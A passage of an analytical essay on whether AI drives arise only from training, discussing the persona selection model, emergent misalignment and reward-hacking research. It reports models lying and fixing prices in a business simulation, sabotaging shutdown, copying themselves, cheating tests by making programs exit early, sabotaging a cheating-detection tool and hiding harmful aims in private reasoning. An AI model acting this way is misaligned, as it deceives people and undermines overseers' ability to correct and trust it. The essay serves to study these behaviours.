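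Drexler's condition therefore protects us from translation programs, but we can infer less from it about agents with long projects. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximize a business's profit. It fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. Drexler proposes dividing large projects among systems with limited tasks and leaving the decisions to people. That could work, but it is advice about what to build rather than evidence about the agents that developers already sell.

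Evidence that today's models try to survive is hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses a test that led the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton to say of chatbots, "They want to survive like we do." The testers told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs and explained how it might copy itself to another server. A model that copies itself after that may only be following instructions. When the magazine asked Hinton about this, he gave Omohundro's argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will work out that it has to survive.

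A 2025 experiment by the non-profit Palisade Research comes closer to a fair test. The researchers gave language models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models sabotaged the shutdown, in some conditions up to 97 per cent of the time, and some did so even when the instructions told them to allow it. The rate varied greatly with the wording of the instructions. But the shutdown also prevented the models from finishing their work, so the result could come from the same drive to complete tasks that seems to have caused the hacking incidents. Researchers could separate this from a drive to survive by making shutdown part of the task. An agent that wants to survive only to do its work should then be willing to stop.

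If survival is only a means, it is debatable whether it counts as an extra drive. A defender of the completeness claim could say that the system has only one drive, to finish its work, and that training selected for it. The hummingbird's liking for erythritol raised the same difficulty. The distinction would matter little to someone trying to switch off an agent in the middle of a long project.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects to the idea of AI systems with goals. He argues that evolved creatures have drives that persist across situations and are tied to a sense of self, whereas an AI system has only the narrow targets that people program into it and sits idle until someone gives it a task. Chatbots do wait for a task, but an agent may need only one instruction to keep acting for hours, and people don't program a language model's tendencies. One of Boudry's readers made a similar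 objection to his argument and expected agents with coherent long-term goals to arrive soon.

### Motives learned from human writing

The text that language models learn from raises a more direct challenge to the completeness claim. Almost all of its writers wanted to stay alive, and most also wanted money, affection or revenge at some point. Models can learn to imitate these desires, a route that *The Resource Frame* calls the "mimicry channel". Drexler accepts that models learn such patterns and can act on them, but he thinks context-dependent patterns are easier to change than an animal's basic drives.

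Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe how this could happen, beginning with pretraining. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a network has to represent what David wants and knows. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it by having David write a lukewarm reference. After predicting an enormous number of such texts, a network can simulate many characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional robots and anonymous forum users.

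Developers then give the network dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and it predicts what the Assistant will say next. Further training refines the network's idea of who the Assistant is. If training strengthens a response *y* to a request *x*, the model asks, in effect, what sort of character would give that response. We can write this as an application of Bayes' rule, in which *c* is a possible character:

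*P*(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*) *P*(*c*)

Training a model on a response makes the characters who would probably have given it more likely, along with all their other traits. Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that later training only updates these probabilities. But in one study they cite, fewer than 1 per cent of the internal features that researchers identified were specific to the later stage of training. Another found that the direction in a network's internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant already exists after pretraining, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

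Some odd behaviour is easy to explain this way. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the usual explanation that fruit was once scarce and sugar is now abundant, but it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending machine told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning gets worse when it does. Training for good performance seems unlikely to have selected for that panic, but a human player in the same position might well panic.

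Other examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers once gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about hiding its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a cliché from writing about dangerous AI. This shows that the model knows the cliché, not that it has a drive to make paperclips. A drive has to appear across many situations, including ones where the prompt doesn't suggest it.

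An experiment with coin tosses gives better evidence of a preference that training didn't select for. The researchers wrote a user's message that promised one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict the result as part of the user's message. In one version, heads meant a sum about dice and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The same bias appeared across 50 variants in which the researchers changed the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, while the base model typically gave each side about an even chance. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful tasks, but it presumably never rewarded the model for predicting that coins would land on the side with the harmless task, so the preference had spread beyond the Assistant's own replies to its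 predictions of the user's text.

Marks and colleagues don't know whether characters account for all of a model's aims. The network itself might have aims and only play the part of the Assistant, which people illustrate with a many-tentacled monster wearing a mask. As evidence against this, they observe that models outside a chat usually just continue the text. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a bare request for a poem about cats as part of a computer file and completed the file. A network might also learn to switch between characters in whatever way keeps users talking. The system would then have a drive to hold people's attention that none of its characters had, but training would have selected for that drive.

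The account explains how a survival drive could arise without selection for survival. People want to live, and HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills its crew to avoid being switched off. A network that draws on such characters could resist shutdown too, and later training wouldn't remove this tendency unless the tendency affected the reward. Boudry regards such behaviour as a performance, and cites the AI researcher Séb Krier's remark that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say. That is a good reason to distrust dramatic tests, but a model with access to real tools can still do damage while playing a part. Developers also train the model to play the Assistant in nearly every conversation, so the Assistant's traits may be much more stable than those of a character in a single story.

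### When training on one fault produces others

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. The examples contained nothing about people or power. The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

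They also trained models on variations of the data. A model trained on secure code didn't become hostile, so training on code wasn't the cause. A model trained on the same insecure code didn't become hostile either when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a computer security class. When the training data had flawed code only in response to prompts with a certain phrase, the model became hostile only when the prompt contained that phrase.

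The persona account explains why the user's request matters so much. The table gives made-up probabilities for three characters the Assistant might be. In it, an honest expert slips in an unrequested flaw 1 per cent of the time, a careless programmer 10 per cent and a malicious one 50 per cent.

| Character | Before training | After one flawed answer | After three | After three, if the user asked for flaws |
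|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest expert | 90% | 33% | under 1% | 90% |
| Careless programmer | 8% | 30% | 3% | 8% |
| Malicious programmer | 2% | 37% | 97% | 2% |

In the last column, all three characters would write the flawed code, so the code doesn't help identify which one is writing. Marks and colleagues compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. There is also more direct evidence for the account. Researchers studying GPT-4o found an internal feature that became more active in the hostile models. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. In another case, training a model to use outdated names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the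 nineteenth century.

Betley and colleagues deliberately put a fault in their training data, and most of their evidence is what the models said. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train Claude. They first gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, such as making a program exit early so that its tests appear to pass. They then trained it on tasks where such tricks worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, although no task rewarded it for that.

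When the researchers asked the model to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 per cent of the time. In about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning included plans to hide harmful aims. After ordinary safety training on chats, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the instructions during training to say that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This is hard to explain if cheating itself makes a model malicious, but it fits the view that the model infers from its own behaviour what sort of character it is.

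Later results support the same conclusion. The model that Anthropic trained to exploit faulty graders often attacked in the simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, though no production model did. But the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b seemed eager to please graders rather than malicious, so learning to cheat may not always give a model the same character. Marks and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, which found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved systems made it behave better.

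### Did pretraining select these traits?

Unlike the hunger of meat chickens, the sabotage in MacDiarmid's experiment was a by-product, in the biologist's sense, of reinforcement learning. A wish to sabotage detection tools didn't help the model pass its programming tests. The wish seems to have developed because the kind of character who cheats on tests might also sabotage such tools. So if "training" means reinforcement learning, the completeness claim is false of this model.

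Pretraining favoured the ability to continue a saboteur's story as readily as a nurse's, but it didn't favour behaving like either of them in a conversation with a user. A defender of the completeness claim could argue that pretraining is also training, and that it selected the model's knowledge of cheats and saboteurs because this knowledge helped it to predict text. But if we counted every character a network can imitate as a selected drive, the claim would be true of almost anything a language model did, and we couldn't use it to predict what a model would do.

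Winters and thieves affected which of a squirrel's ancestors survived, and graders affect a language model's behaviour in much the same way. But the model's training environment also includes descriptions of other creatures' wants. Many of those wants evolved in the ancestral environment of humans. If a model resists shutdown because it learned to from books by people who fear death, its behaviour fits the conditions in which our ancestors lived. The training text also includes science fiction, the output of earlier chatbots and many arguments about whether AI systems will want to survive.

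Saying which part of training a drive came from is therefore more informative than saying that it fits the training environment. Experiments like Tice and colleagues' could help identify the source. Researchers could train otherwise identical models with and without stories about self-preservation in the pretraining text, then give both a long task and a warning of shutdown. If only the model trained on the stories resisted, the stories would be the likely source. If both resisted equally during the task but did not resist once it was done, the resistance more likely came from their own reasoning that they needed to keep running to finish the task.
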